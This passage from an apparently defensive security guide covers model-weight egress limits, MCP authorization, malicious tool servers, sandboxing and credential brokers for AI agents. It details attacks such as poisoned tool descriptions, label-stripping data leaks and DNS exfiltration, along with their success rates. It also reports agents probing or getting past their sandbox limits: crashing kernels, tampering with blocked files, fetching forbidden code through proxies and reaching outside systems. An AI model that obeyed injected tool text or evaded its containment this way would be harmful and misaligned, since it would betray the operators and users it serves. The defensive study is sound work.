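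A limit on outgoing data must let real replies through. Brown and colleagues assume that a typical user receives ten 500-word pages of text a day, or about 30 kilobytes. For 100,000 users, that is 3 gigabytes a day, an average of 0.28 megabits per second. If the operator allows three times that speed to cover busy hours, a thief could use the remaining 6 gigabytes a day to take the full weights in 23 days, or the 10-gigabyte version in under two. A daily cap close to real use therefore protects the weights much better than a cap on speed alone.

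Images weaken the defense because one 1-megabyte image per user per day adds 100 gigabytes, enough to hide the compressed weights many times over. Streaming can also use up the allowance, since servers often wrap each token in a message of a hundred bytes or more. Sending plain tokens across the limited link and adding the wrapping on the other side avoids this. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* also proposes compressing the text, which shrinks more easily than weights do. In the strictest version of its proposal, the most capable model only answers short questions from a weaker model, which writes the full reply.

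If the operator also inspects outgoing traffic, the thief has to hide the weights inside normal-looking replies. Brown and colleagues estimate the time this takes in days as T = Mc/(ENs), where M is the model's size in bits, c is the fraction left after compression, E is the number of bits each account receives per day, N is the number of accounts, and s is the share of each reply that can carry hidden data. With 10,000 accounts and a tenth of each text reply carrying hidden data, the 10-gigabyte version would take 335 days. If the operator had a 1% chance of noticing each day, the thief would have about a 3% chance of finishing undetected. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) proposes checking the server's outputs for smuggled data, which should lower the share of each reply a thief can use.

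The limit on outbound data has to run on a separate network device, because an intruder with full control of the server could remove a limit set there. It must also count logs, backups and copies sent to other data centers. To test it, the operator can try to send a large dummy file from an inference server and confirm that the transfer stops and an alarm goes off. When real demand reaches the limit, replies to users stall until someone raises it.

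In May 2025, Anthropic said it had put "preliminary egress bandwidth controls", which limit how fast data can leave, around its model weights. It expected the limits to become low enough over time to make it very hard to steal weights unnoticed. Introducing them also forced the company to work out what data was leaving its systems. Its accompanying report says it might eventually have to keep weights on networks with no outside connection. Employees who need access to weights must use a physical security key, give a reason and get a second person's approval, and the permission expires automatically.

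Anthropic's security standard for these models aimed to stop corporate espionage teams, but not sophisticated insiders or state attackers who target the company specifically. *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments* argues that the espionage teams include ones at Google, Microsoft and Amazon, whose clouds run Anthropic's models, and that Anthropic probably isn't protected against them. Anthropic has published only an outline of its controls, so outsiders can't determine whether it is. An egress limit is little use against a host's own staff, who may be able to change the limit or remove a disk. Keeping the weights encrypted protects better against them.

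### An exploited server inside the boundary

Attestation shows which software started, but not whether it has flaws. If an attacker exploits a bug in an approved inference server, the attacker's code runs inside the protected virtual machine, where prompts and weights are readable. The hash recorded at startup stays the same, so a later attestation may still look valid. Limits on outbound data don't protect prompts either, because a 1,000-token prompt is only about 4 kilobytes, small enough to fit within them.

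The approved software is also very large. Shi and colleagues count 146,000 lines of code in vLLM and 2.4 million in PyTorch. GIFT's monitor, which holds the keys and readable prompts instead of the inference server, has only 5,600 lines. GIFT's confidential version reduced throughput by up to 7% in most tests, and by more only with speculative decoding, in which the server predicts several tokens ahead.

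Apple takes similar precautions in the Google Cloud version of Private Cloud Compute. A separate process reads incoming network data. Another confidential virtual machine, isolated from outside input, holds the attested keys, so an attacker who exploits the inference server shouldn't be able to copy them. Apple also restarts the shared inference software frequently, and some operators may see frequent restarts as a cheaper substitute for confidential computing.

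After patching software on an untrusted host, the owner also has to remove the old version's hash from the key service's approved list. Otherwise, the host can start the vulnerable version again, pass attestation, receive the key to the weights and exploit the flaw.

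## Deciding which tool servers an agent may use and with what authority

The defenses described so far protect the machines that run the model. An attacker can do a lot of damage through the agent's tools, such as the online shop's refund function, without compromising those machines. So the operator has to decide which tool servers the agent may use and what each call may do.

### How a tool call gets permission

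MCP takes its authorization rules from OAuth, a standard that lets a program act for a person with limited rights and without the person's password. Under Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026), a separate *authorization server*, often the company's login system, checks who the person is and issues *access tokens*. A token is a string that the client presents with each request. When the shop's agent first looks up a customer's charges, the exchange goes like this:

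1. The client sends its request without a token. The tool server refuses with a 401 error, which contains the address of a description of the server and normally lists the *scopes* the request needs. A scope is a named permission, such as `charges:read`.
2. The client reads the description, finds the authorization server's address in it, and contacts that server.
3. The client opens the clerk's browser at the authorization server. It states the scopes it wants and the tool server it wants them for, and it sends a hash of a secret it has just generated.
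4. The clerk approves. The client receives a one-time code and exchanges it for a token by revealing the secret, so a thief who intercepts only the code can't use it.
5. The client repeats its request with the token. The tool server checks that the token is valid, that its scopes cover the call, and that the token's *audience*, the server it was issued for, is this server.

If the clerk then asks for a refund, the tool server should refuse with a 403 error that names the missing scope, such as `refunds:write`. The client then requests a new token that covers both permissions.

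This exchange can go wrong in two ways. First, the tool server supplies the addresses in step 2, so a malicious server can send the client to an internal service, such as the one that provides a cloud machine's credentials. Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* therefore recommends blocking private addresses. Second, if the refusal in step 1 lists no scopes, the client requests every scope the server publishes. If the server publishes all its scopes, the client can end up with a token that covers all of them.

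Authorization is also optional in MCP. A local tool server, which the host starts as a program on the same machine, doesn't use this exchange and takes its credentials from its environment. *MCP's new spec turns a planted prompt into a stolen credential* (Kale, 2026) cites a scan by the company Censys that found 12,520 MCP services on the public internet in April 2026. The count doesn't show how many required a token.

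The shop's tool server still has to call the billing system, but the specification forbids it from forwarding the clerk's token, which would be the easiest way. Suppose the billing system and a parcel-tracking tool both accept any token from the company's login system. If the tracking server becomes malicious, it can use the token the clerk's client sends it to issue refunds in the clerk's name. The audience check prevents this only if every server performs it.

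Forwarding the token also makes the billing system log the call under the clerk's client instead of the tool server that made it. The tool server should instead get its own token from the billing system's authorization server, as Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026) requires. WorkOS (2026), which sells login software, reports that many developers still omit both the audience check and the client's statement of which server a token is for.

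### From the first release to July 2026

MCP's first release, in November 2024, had no authorization framework. The March 2025 revision added one based on OAuth 2.1, along with annotations that let a server label its tools as read-only or destructive (Model Context Protocol, 2025). The June revision moved the work of logging users in and issuing tokens from tool servers to separate authorization servers (Parecki, 2025). It also required clients to name the target server in each token request, to keep malicious servers from obtaining tokens for other services (Model Context Protocol, 2025). The November revision added a way to request extra scopes only when a call needs them (Model Context Protocol, 2025).

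The July 28, 2026 revision of the Model Context Protocol is the largest so far. The protocol's *Key Changes* (2026) lists the removal of *sessions*, which had tied a client's requests together. Any copy of a tool server can now answer any request, which makes it easier to add, replace or restart copies. Without sessions, developers have to do several checks themselves.

| Change in July 2026 | What the developer must now do | What can happen otherwise |
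|---|---|---|
| State that spans several calls travels as a *handle*, such as a shopping-cart number | Tie each handle to the user named in the verified token | Anyone who learns the number can use the cart |
| A server that needs more input packs its unfinished work into a string, which the client returns | Sign or encrypt the string, and check the user, the expiry time and the original request | A client raises the amount of a refund between two steps |
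| Web headers repeat the name of the tool | Reject requests whose headers and body disagree | A gateway approves a lookup and the server carries out a refund |
| Tool lists have a label that allows or forbids shared caching | Mark lists that differ between users as private | One tenant receives another's tool list |

Under the specification, servers must never treat possession of a handle as proof of identity. Kale warns that an attacker can obtain a handle by planting text in a support ticket, and calls such a handle a valid credential, but that is true only on servers that skip the check in the first row.

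The second row leaves a gap even when the developer does everything it lists. Suppose the clerk confirms a refund and the client sends the signed string twice within a minute. The user, time and request all match, so the shop pays twice. Model Context Protocol's *Multi Round-Trip Requests* (2026) therefore requires servers to keep their own record of strings that must work only once. A refund server still needs a shared database, even if the protocol is stateless. MCP's official Python library signs and checks the strings, according to Model Context Protocol's *request_state* page, but developers who write servers from scratch have to build this themselves.

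The July revision also tightened the login exchange. An attacker who runs one authorization server could trick a client into sending it a code that another server issued. The secret in step 4 doesn't prevent this, because the client sends the attacker the secret along with the code. Clients must now compare the name of the server that issued the code with the name they expected. But authorization servers don't yet have to include their name, and the check doesn't protect a client when an honest server leaves it out.

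### Four ways a tool server can attack

All of these rules establish who is calling whom. A malicious server can follow them perfectly.

A server can poison the description that the model reads when choosing a tool. *When MCP Servers Attack* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a tool whose description instructs the model to call it after every other tool, as a "security check", and pass it their results. The tool's author then receives everything the agent looks up.

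A server can also change its definition after someone has approved it. *TrustShiftProbe* (Rostamzadeh, Narula and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2025 flaw called MCPoison, in which coding agents kept trusting an approved tool after an attacker had changed the command behind it.

Attackers give lookalike servers names that can be mistaken for those of genuine ones. In one of Zhao and colleagues' examples, the genuine PayPal server is called `paypal-mcp-server` and the attacker's is called `official-paypal-server`. A model offered both may well pick the attacker's.

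Finally, a server can turn malicious after people come to depend on it. The postmark-mcp package had a clean record over 15 versions before an update began sending the data it processed to an outside address. Because postmark-mcp was a package, an operator who had pinned an earlier version would have been unaffected. A remote server's behavior can change in the same way without a visible update.

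### How often the attacks work

Zhao and colleagues built one malicious server for each of 12 kinds of attack. They installed the servers in Claude Desktop, the code editor Cursor and an application made with the open-source framework fast-agent. The models tested were GPT-4o, o3, Claude Sonnet 4, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. They tried each attack 15 times on each combination of application and model. The table gives some of the results.

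| Where the attack was | Average success | Range across combinations |
|---|---|---|
| Launch settings, startup code or the code behind a tool | 100% | 100% |
| Text returned by a tool | 100% | 100% |
| The server's name and description | 94% | 67–100% |
| A tool's description | 89% | 0–100% |
| A document or other data the server offers | 68% | 0–100% |

The result in the first row doesn't depend on the model, because startup code on a local server runs before the model receives any input. The results for poisoned tool descriptions depend heavily on the application. With GPT-4o, the attack always succeeded in fast-agent and never did in Cursor. When the researchers gave fast-agent Cursor's system prompt, the success rate fell from 100% to 6.7%, or one attempt in 15. These models are now old, and newer ones may resist poisoned text better.

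The researchers then generated 120 malicious servers from ready-made parts and ran two scanners on them. *mcp-scan*, which mostly examines tool descriptions, detected 4 of the 120. Tencent's *AI-Infra-Guard*, which has a language model read the code, was much better at detecting malicious code than misleading text. It caught all 10 servers with malicious startup code, but only 4 of the 10 with poisoned tool descriptions and 2 of the 10 with malicious tool results.

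Each AI-Infra-Guard scan took about ten minutes and cost about $0.50, so scanning 30 servers would take about five hours and cost about $15. mcp-scan has to start a server before scanning it, which runs any malicious startup code, so it belongs on an isolated machine without credentials. All 120 servers in the test were malicious, so the test didn't measure how often the scanners raise false alarms.

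TrustShiftProbe tests agents against a tool server that returns unaltered results for a number of calls and then starts to alter them, without changing its tool definitions. Its 360 tasks cover financial analysis, navigation, web browsing and code repositories. The six models tested were GPT-5, GPT-4.1, o4-mini, Claude Opus 4.8, Grok 4.3 and Qwen3.5 Flash. In sessions where the agent received an altered result, the attacks succeeded 69.5% of the time on average, ranging from 60.2% for GPT-5 to 74.1% for GPT-4.1.

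Rostamzadeh and colleagues conclude that corrupting an agent's work succeeds and stealing data mostly fails, but they seem to understate the risk of data theft. The models resisted when a server tried to get them to fetch secrets such as SSH keys, which worked at most 11.4% of the time. When a server instead tried to make the agent disclose private data by quietly removing the labels that marked it as private, the attack succeeded 90.8% of the time.

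The researchers also say the honest phase makes the models less cautious, but they leave varying its length to later work, so the results don't show how much it contributes. Scanners that run before installation should miss these attacks because nothing is wrong with the server at that point. This prediction is based on the attack's design, not on a scanner test.

The paper's defense, SHIELD, sits between the agent and the tool server. It learns what normal results look like during the honest phase and blocks later results that differ too much. SHIELD lowered the attacks' average success rate from 69.5% to 42.7%. One of the nine attacks withholds data, which no filter can restore. If that attack is excluded and the other eight are weighted equally, the average falls from about 66% to about 36%.

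SHIELD worked best when an attack left visible traces. It cut the success rate from 87.9% to 38.3% for attacks that reversed a result's meaning. When the server returned genuine data about the wrong company or repository, the success rate fell only from 90.6% to 74.0%, because the reply looks normal.

### Where existing defenses are thin

*MCP-DPT* (Rostamzadeh, Narula and colleagues, 2026) lists six places where a defense can act: the model, the host application, the client software, the tool server, the network between them, and the registries and packages through which people get tools. For each attack, its taxonomy names the earliest place where someone could prevent it and a fallback if that fails.

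They mapped published and commercial defenses onto this scheme and found that most protect individual tools, with the main gaps in the host application, the network and the supply of packages. The map shows what defenses are designed to cover, which may be more than they achieve, as Zhao and colleagues' scanner results suggest. Still, it gives operators a reason to start with the parts that scanners don't reach. A registry covers the supply of tools, a gateway covers the network, and human approval belongs in the host.

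### Approving servers and pinning their definitions

The operator starts with a *registry*, a list of the only tool servers that agents may use. Each entry records the server's exact address or package digest, its owner, the tools and scopes it needs, the data it will receive, and who approved it. For a local server, the reviewer should also read the launch command. Zhao and colleagues give an example of a command that starts a container with the machine's whole disk attached.

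A registry keeps out lookalike servers and servers that someone found on a public list, but only if the host application refuses to connect to any unregistered server. Otherwise, an attacker can do what the injected prompt did to GitHub Copilot and write a new server into an assistant's settings file. The operator can test this by adding an unregistered server to the settings and confirming that the host won't connect to it.

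Reviewing 30 servers for the registry takes about 60 hours, at two hours each, and developers have to wait for new tools. If the wait is long, some will bypass the review. The registry adds no delay to calls. *MCP Server Authentication in 2026* (Raj, 2026) describes Enterprise-Managed Authorization, an MCP feature from June 2026 that makes the official route easier. The company's login system grants access to approved servers, so employees don't have to authorize each one.

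An approved server can still change, so the registry should also store a hash of each tool's name, description, input format and annotations. Each time the client or gateway fetches the tool list, it hashes the tools again and withholds any that don't match until someone approves the new version. Sorting the tools first avoids false alarms, because servers can return them in any order. The check should use the list each user receives, because a malicious server could show the reviewer a clean one. For a local server, the operator also pins the package version and removes any launch option that installs updates automatically.

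This blocks changed definitions and would have blocked the bad postmark-mcp update. It can't block a description that was already malicious when someone approved it, or a remote server that changes its results without changing its definitions, as in TrustShiftProbe.

Hashing 50 tool definitions takes well under a millisecond. The integrations that break when a definition changes are far more disruptive. If each of 30 servers changes a definition once a month and each review takes 15 minutes, the reviews take 7.5 hours a month. If each change also waits a day for review, each affected tool is unavailable one day in 30, or available 96.7% of the time. A local server can keep running its old version during the review but a remote one can't, so reviews of remote servers should come first.

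It's tempting to approve small wording changes automatically, but a poisoned description may be exactly that.

### Sending calls through a tool gateway

A *tool gateway* is a service that every tool call must pass through. It compares the call with the registry, checks the hashes, rejects tools and arguments that the agent doesn't need, and logs each call, which MCP doesn't require. The July revision makes this easier, because the tool's name now appears in an HTTP header that the gateway can read without opening the message. The Agentic AI Foundation explains that the server must reject any request whose header and body don't match. It is safer for the gateway to make the same comparison, because an older server may not.

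A gateway blocks calls to unlisted servers and forbidden tools. It cannot control a local tool server that exchanges messages directly with the host, unless the operator puts that server behind the gateway too. It also allows permitted calls that return false results. If it checks each call separately, it will miss harm that builds up over several permitted calls, as well as tools that run up costs.

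Like the proxy in front of the model, a nearby tool gateway should add only a few milliseconds per call. Statistical checks on results, like SHIELD's, take a few milliseconds more. SHIELD can also have a language model check each result. If each check takes one second and the agent has to wait for it, a task with 20 tool calls takes 20 seconds longer.

False alarms are a bigger problem. SHIELD flagged 7.7% of honest results, which the researchers call low. If the errors are independent, a task with 10 honest calls would have a 55% chance of at least one false alarm. Most operators should probably use such a filter to raise alerts, and let it block results only in tasks where a false answer would do serious harm.

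Like the model gateway, the tool gateway attracts attackers because it holds credentials. It can also create a weakness if it uses one fixed identity with an outside service. Suppose the clerk has already approved the gateway there, and the service stores this approval in a browser cookie. An attacker registers a new client with the gateway and sends the clerk a link. When the clerk opens it, the service finds the cookie and skips its approval page, and the attacker receives a code that gives access in the clerk's name. To prevent this, the gateway must ask the clerk to approve each client separately before contacting the service.

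### One narrow token per server

The agent should hold a separate, short-lived token for each tool server, with only the scopes it needs. A malicious server then can't use its token anywhere else, and someone who steals a token for reading charges can't use it to issue refunds. Operators can check that a token for one server gets a 401 error from every other server, and that a read-only token gets a 403 error when it requests a refund.

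Scopes don't limit how an agent uses the permissions it has. If its token allows refunds, text hidden in a customer's notes can still make the agent issue them. The tool server therefore needs its own rules. The shop could allow refunds only for the customer on the open ticket, only to the card used for the purchase, and only up to $200. The server would then reject a planted request to refund a hundred orders to one card, even if the agent tried to carry it out.

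Fetching tokens takes little time. A client that uses 12 servers with one-hour tokens fetches 12 tokens an hour in the background. Setting up the permissions is harder. Some clients don't name the target server when they request a token, and some authorization servers ignore the name, so the operator may have to replace the client or authorization server, or leave the integration out. People also tire of permission pages. MCP's guidance warns that users turn down requests that list too many scopes, while asking for one scope at a time interrupts them repeatedly. It recommends grouping scopes that people commonly use together into one request.

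### Asking a person before consequential calls

The host or gateway should wait for a person to approve payments, deletions, messages to outsiders and changes to access rights. The operator has to decide which tools need this approval, because servers label their own tools and a malicious server can label a destructive tool as read-only.

The approval page should show the actual arguments, such as the customer, the amount and the card, rather than a summary by the model, which could contain the attacker's wording. The approval should apply only to those arguments, expire soon and work once. The tool server shouldn't ask for approval itself, because a malicious server can skip the question or use such questions to collect data. In one of Zhao and colleagues' examples, a restaurant-booking tool offers a free meal to users who enter their government ID number.

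A careful reviewer will catch a refund to an unknown card but will probably miss a reasonable-looking request based on false data, such as a refund requested because the tool server reported a double charge that never happened. For large sums, the reviewer should check the charge directly in the billing system.

Having a person approve every tool call is impractical. If the shop's agents make 2,000 calls a day and each approval takes 10 seconds, someone spends about five and a half hours a day approving them and is unlikely to read much by the end. If only the 40 refunds need approval, the work takes less than seven minutes a day. A refund requested at night waits until morning unless someone is on duty. The shop can shorten the queue by automatically approving refunds under $20, up to a daily total it can afford to lose.

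## Limiting what a compromised agent runtime can reach

Token scopes and approvals restrict the calls an agent makes through a tool server, but an agent that can run code can also write a script that reads files, opens network connections and searches for passwords without calling any registered tool. The operator should therefore assume that an attacker will eventually control the agent runtime, or a tool process running beside it, and should limit in advance what that attacker will find there.

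### Containers, gVisor and small virtual machines

A *sandbox* is an environment that limits what the code inside it can access. The usual choices are an ordinary container, a container with gVisor, and a small virtual machine.

Ordinary containers share the host's kernel, so code inside them sends its *system calls* (requests for files, memory and network connections) directly to that kernel. Agents sometimes trigger kernel bugs by accident. *DeepSeek Elastic Compute (DSec)* (Huang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) describes the platform on which the Chinese AI company DeepSeek trains and tests its agents. One agent read a special kernel file while searching every file from the root directory down, and crashed the kernel. Another was supposed to send attack commands to a separate target machine, but ran them in its own container and crashed the kernel. After DeepSeek blocked access to certain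 files, an agent tried to swap their contents into a file it could read, which corrupted the filesystem's records and shut the filesystem down.

DeepSeek uses AppArmor, a Linux feature that limits which files and sockets a process can use, even when it runs as root. Huang and colleagues say such controls are not a general defense against kernel bugs.

gVisor puts a second kernel between the container and the host. This kernel, called Sentry, is an ordinary program that intercepts the container's system calls and handles most of them itself. An attacker has to exploit a bug in Sentry first, and then another in the smaller set of host functions that Sentry uses.

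A *microVM* is a small virtual machine with its own kernel. Firecracker runs microVMs with only a few emulated devices, and Kata Containers puts each container in a lightweight virtual machine. An attacker who takes over the guest kernel still has to break through the processor's virtualization boundary. The remaining targets are the emulated devices, the part of the host kernel that runs virtual machines, and any folder or socket the operator shares with the guest.

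Shared folders are a common weak point. Two flaws in Docker Sandboxes, an isolation product for AI agents, let a malicious guest escape the shared workspace and reach the host's files through symbolic links (files that point to other files). Security NEXT's *隔離実行環境「Docker Sandboxes」に複数脆弱性* (2026) lists their severity scores as 9.4 and 8.7 out of 10. Docker fixed both on September 7, 2026, and told customers who couldn't upgrade to use clone mode and not add writable host folders.

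Giving the guest a copy of the files is safer. *Tracekit Box* (Ghosh, 2026) describes an open-source system that starts a Firecracker virtual machine for each job and copies the project into it, leaving out credential files. The agent's changes come back as a patch, and a program on the host checks each file before writing anything to the real project.

The software that manages sandboxes can also have vulnerabilities. In August 2026, NVIDIA fixed a flaw that let code escape from OpenShell, its sandbox for agents. Security NEXT's *NVIDIA「NemoClaw」「OpenShell」に複数脆弱性* (2026) lists the flaw's severity as 9.9. Sandbox software needs the same patch deadline as inference servers.

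### What isolation costs

*Caging the Agents* (2026), which describes a security design for health-care agents, reports gVisor's runtime overhead. Ghosh gives Firecracker's boot time, and the numbers of sandboxes per machine are DeepSeek's maximums. The figures come from different systems, so they rank the options only roughly.

| Boundary | What hostile code can attack next | Startup | Running cost |
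|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary container | The host kernel and anything shared with the container | Mostly the time to load the image | Up to 3,200 per machine |
| gVisor | Sentry, then the host functions it uses | No machine to boot, but the image still has to load | 2–5 ms per new TCP connection, and about 20–40% on sequential file reads |
| Firecracker microVM | Emulated devices, the host's virtualization code, shared folders | Low hundreds of milliseconds, plus loading the image | Up to 800 per machine |

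If a microVM takes 200 milliseconds to boot, an agent that runs 40 scripts waits 8 seconds when each script gets a new microVM, but 0.2 seconds when they all share one. *Sandlock* (2026) argues that even a container is too heavy for a Python script that runs for 50 milliseconds. Its design confines a single process with features built into Linux and aims to start in under 10 milliseconds. The process still uses the host's kernel, so this method works better as a second layer inside a microVM than as a replacement for one.

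Loading software often takes longer than booting. In one test, DeepSeek started 8,192 containers on 10 machines. The work took over 60 minutes when each machine first downloaded complete images, and about 35 minutes when it fetched files as the containers needed them. *Readie* (2026) addresses the same delay for Python packages by starting sandboxes from memory snapshots with the packages already loaded. Reusing one warm sandbox saves even more time, but it may leave one customer's files and processes in place when the next customer's code arrives.

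*Caging the Agents* considers gVisor's overhead unimportant because the model takes 500 to 3,000 milliseconds to answer. That is reasonable for an agent that mostly waits for the model. But a coding agent that compiles and tests a large project reads many more files, and gVisor would add 12 to 24 seconds to a minute of sequential reads. *Sandlock* also warns that some build tools depend on details of system calls that gVisor handles differently.

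*Airlock* (2026) timed complete tasks on two designs, one with stronger isolation and one that kept the agent and its supervising software in the same virtual machine. Both ran the agent OpenClaw with the model GPT-6.1 Sol. The stronger isolation raised local work time from 15.5 to 20.7 seconds per task, or 33%. The user's total wait rose by only 7%, from 85.7 to 91.4 seconds, because model calls took up more than 70% of it. Network-heavy tasks slowed down more, while disk-heavy ones hardly slowed down at all.

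MicroVMs also need more memory. By DeepSeek's per-machine maximums, 3,200 simultaneous agents would need one machine with containers or four with microVMs. A company with 50 agents would need only one such machine with either method. In another DeepSeek test, letting the microVMs share one copy of common files cut peak memory use by 40%, though peak processor use rose from 26.5% to 41.4%.

Running each job in its own microVM is usually worth the overhead when a model or a stranger wrote the code. gVisor is a good second choice on rented machines that don't allow nested virtualization. An ordinary container is enough only for code the operator would be willing to run directly on the host.

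### Why GPU access weakens isolation

Letting a container use a GPU gives hostile code more to attack. The container has to communicate with the GPU's driver, part of which runs in the host kernel, and privileged software on the host has to connect the GPU to the container before the container starts.

The NVIDIA Container Toolkit makes this connection. It runs small programs called *hooks* on the host during container setup. In July 2025, NVIDIA disclosed that an attacker could use some of these hooks to run code with elevated permissions. *CVE-2025-23266* (MITRE, 2025), NVIDIA's entry in the public catalog of vulnerabilities, gives the flaw a severity of 9.0 and classes it as an untrusted search path, meaning that a program looks for its files in places an attacker can control. According to SC Media, the attacker needed a container image with a three-line exploit and a malicious library.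 Wiz, which found the flaw, says this gave the container full root access to the host.

NVIDIA's bulletin listed as affected Toolkit versions up to 1.17.7 and versions up to 25.3.0 of its GPU Operator, which installs the Toolkit across a Kubernetes cluster. The Hacker News (2025) reported that the fixes are in 1.17.8 and 25.3.1. Wiz estimated that 37% of cloud environments could be vulnerable. That figure counts environments with the affected software, many of which probably didn't let strangers supply images. Running only signed images from trusted builders would have blocked the attack route that SC Media describes.

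Red Hat's *CVE-2026-24260* describes a later flaw in Toolkit versions through 1.19.0, in which an attacker could change something after the Toolkit checked it but before the Toolkit used it. On September 30, 2026, NVIDIA disclosed 98 flaws in its GPU display driver, 63 of them rated high, according to Security NEXT's *NVIDIA製GPU関連ソフトに脆弱性* (2026). Some were in the part of the driver that runs in the kernel.

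ThreatRoundup's *NVIDIA Driver Bugs Opened the Door to NHN Cloud’s Hypervisor* (2026) reports that attackers have since exploited driver flaws at NHN Cloud, a cloud provider in South Korea, to breach containers and a hypervisor, and that they installed malware. NHN Cloud logged the first attempt on November 29 but has not said which flaws the attackers used, so it isn't known whether the September patches would have stopped them.

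Most agent runtimes don't need a GPU because the model runs on a separate inference server. They should run on machines without GPUs, which are also cheaper. If an agent has to run its own GPU code, it should have a virtual machine with a whole GPU and its own copy of the driver. An attacker who exploits a driver bug to take control of that virtual machine would then still have to escape it to reach the host. The drawback is that the GPU sits idle whenever the agent does.

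### Keeping credentials out of the runtime

Even a perfect sandbox offers little protection if the company's passwords and keys are inside it, because an intruder can read them from the runtime's settings in seconds and use them from anywhere.

Each runtime, like each application, should have its own identity. With *workload identity*, the platform confirms the program's identity, so nobody has to store a password in it. Kubernetes, for example, can issue a pod a signed token that specifies the pod's account, the service the token is meant for and an expiry time. The runtime presents this token to a credential service, which returns an access token for one system, valid for perhaps 15 minutes. The pod's account should have no rights over the cluster itself.

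Short token lifetimes help most after an intruder has lost control of the runtime, because until then the intruder can keep requesting new tokens. A 15-minute token copied at a random moment stays usable for seven and a half minutes on average, compared with 45 days for a key that the operator replaces every 90 days. Renewal adds little load. If 200 runtimes each use three tokens, they make 2,400 requests an hour, or fewer than one per second. But the credential service becomes critical, because all of those runtimes lose access within 15 minutes if it stops.

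A *secret broker* goes further by never giving the runtime the real key. In Tracekit Box, it works like this:

1. The operator gives the key to a proxy on the host and names the exact websites that may receive it, along with the one request header in which it belongs.
2. The microVM receives a placeholder, a random string with no value outside this setup.
3. The agent's ordinary software puts the placeholder where the key would go. The microVM has no network card, so the request has to go through the proxy.
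4. The proxy checks the website and the header, replaces the placeholder with the real key, and forwards the request.
5. If the website's reply contains the key, the proxy blanks it out before passing the reply on.

If the agent sends the placeholder anywhere else in traffic that the proxy can read, the proxy blocks the request and records the attempt. It also checks for the real key in disguised forms, such as base64, a common way of writing data as text.

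The proxy keeps an intruder from stealing the key, but the intruder can still use it through the proxy while the job runs. If the key allows deleting code repositories, the intruder can delete them, so the key's permissions need to be narrow, as with token scopes for tools. The method also works only for web services that expect a key in a header. A database usually needs a different broker, or a tool server that holds the password.

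The proxy has to decrypt the traffic to replace the placeholder, so Tracekit Box creates a certificate authority for each job. The microVM trusts this authority, which is valid only for the websites with keys. The proxy refuses WebSocket connections and partial downloads on those websites, so some software will fail. All 13 of Tracekit Box's end-to-end checks pass, including one that tries to send a secret in the wrong header. Random malformed input exposed nine bugs, which Ghosh says are fixed. However, these are the developer's own tests, and version 0 doesn't yet run Firecracker's *jailer*, which confines the Firecracker process on the host.

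Operators can check their setup by searching the runtime's settings, files and memory for every key it is allowed to use. The search should find only placeholders.

### A gateway that holds every key

A model gateway is also a broker, but it puts every provider key in one place. If 40 applications share a gateway that holds keys for five providers, an intruder in the gateway gets all five keys. An intruder in one application would get only one key if each application held its own. All 40 applications also have to stop or find another route while the operator replaces the gateway's keys. The flaws in LiteLLM made it possible for an attacker to get this access without an account.

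If each provider key has a spending limit of $2,000 a day, a thief who steals all five on a Friday evening can spend $25,000 by Monday morning, about two and a half days later. If the operator instead splits the applications evenly among four separate gateways, each with its own five keys, each limited to $500 a day, a break-in at one gateway costs at most $6,250 over the same period and exposes the prompts of only about 10 applications.

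With a spare for each gateway, the operator runs eight copies instead of two and manages 20 keys instead of five. Traffic that would have fit under the shared limit may also exceed one of the smaller limits. Splitting helps only if the gateways don't share an administrator account, a key database or a cluster credential, since an intruder could use any of these to get from one gateway to another.

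The operator can also move the keys into a separate broker, which adds them to each request after it leaves the gateway. An intruder in the gateway could still send requests and read replies, but would lose access to the keys when the operator shut the gateway down.

### Limiting where the runtime can connect

A *destination allowlist* lets a runtime connect only to listed destinations. The shop's refund agent, for example, needs only the model gateway and the billing tool server. Like a limit on outbound data, the allowlist has to run where an intruder can't change it, which here means outside the sandbox.

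DeepSeek gives each sandbox its own network filter, which runs in the host's kernel. The filter checks the IP address, port and protocol of each connection, and DeepSeek can change its rules between stages of a task. The rules might allow an agent to reach PyPI, the main source of Python packages, but not npm, the equivalent for JavaScript. Filtering by address is imprecise because many websites can share one address.

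Tracekit Box filters the agent's connections by domain name. Its proxy looks up the address itself and rejects private addresses and those where cloud providers serve machine credentials. It then connects to the exact address it checked, so an attacker can't get around the check by changing the address behind an approved name afterward. The proxy also requires the name in the encrypted connection's opening message to match the name the agent requested.

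Looking up a domain name can leak data. If an intruder looks up a name that begins with a coded password and ends with a domain they own, the lookup sends the password to their name server, even if the firewall blocks every connection that follows. Ghosh cites an OpenAI report from September 2026 about a research agent that reached an outside chatbot this way, through a path its network filter didn't cover. In Tracekit Box, the guest can't make lookups, and the proxy looks up an unlisted name only after approval.

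Even a perfectly enforced allowlist controls only which services an agent contacts directly, and some allowed services will fetch content from elsewhere on request. DeepSeek's agents used Go module proxies, which supply packages for the Go programming language, to get code from GitHub that they weren't meant to have for their tasks. An agent can also send data out through a proxy by requesting a package whose name contains a secret and whose address belongs to an attacker.

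Other allowed services accept data from anyone with an account. If an agent may connect to GitHub, an intruder can use their own key to upload the company's source code to their own repository. They can also send stolen text to an allowed model provider, where it would arrive as a prompt in their account. The allowlist permits both transfers because the destinations are on it. Bandwidth limits can slow the theft of model weights, but they do little against the theft of a password, which is small enough to fit in almost any request.

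The operator can narrow these routes with a package mirror that holds approved packages and never fetches new ones on request. For other services, a proxy can allow only certain web addresses and methods, such as reading from one repository, and can replace any key the agent supplies with the operator's own. *Sandlock* builds in such rules and says the other tools it compares lack them. These rules require the proxy to read the traffic, and someone has to update them when a service changes its addresses.

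The main drawback of an allowlist is that work fails when a legitimate destination is missing. Tracekit Box holds a connection to an unlisted website for up to two minutes so that a person can approve it. At night there may be nobody to do this, so agents that run unattended need a complete list in advance.

In September 2026, Anthropic reported that its models had broken into real outside systems during security tests because a misconfiguration had left the test environments connected to the internet. This incident is a good reason to test egress rules before relying on them.

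The test has to run inside the sandbox. It should try to connect to an allowed website, an unlisted one, a bare IP address and the cloud's credential address, and it should try a DNS lookup under a domain the operator owns. The allowed website should answer, every other connection should fail, and the lookup should not appear in the domain's DNS log.

### Settings the agent cannot change

Coding agents such as OpenAI's Codex look for a file called AGENTS.md in the folder where they start, and follow the instructions in it. In a project folder, the file might explain how to run the tests.

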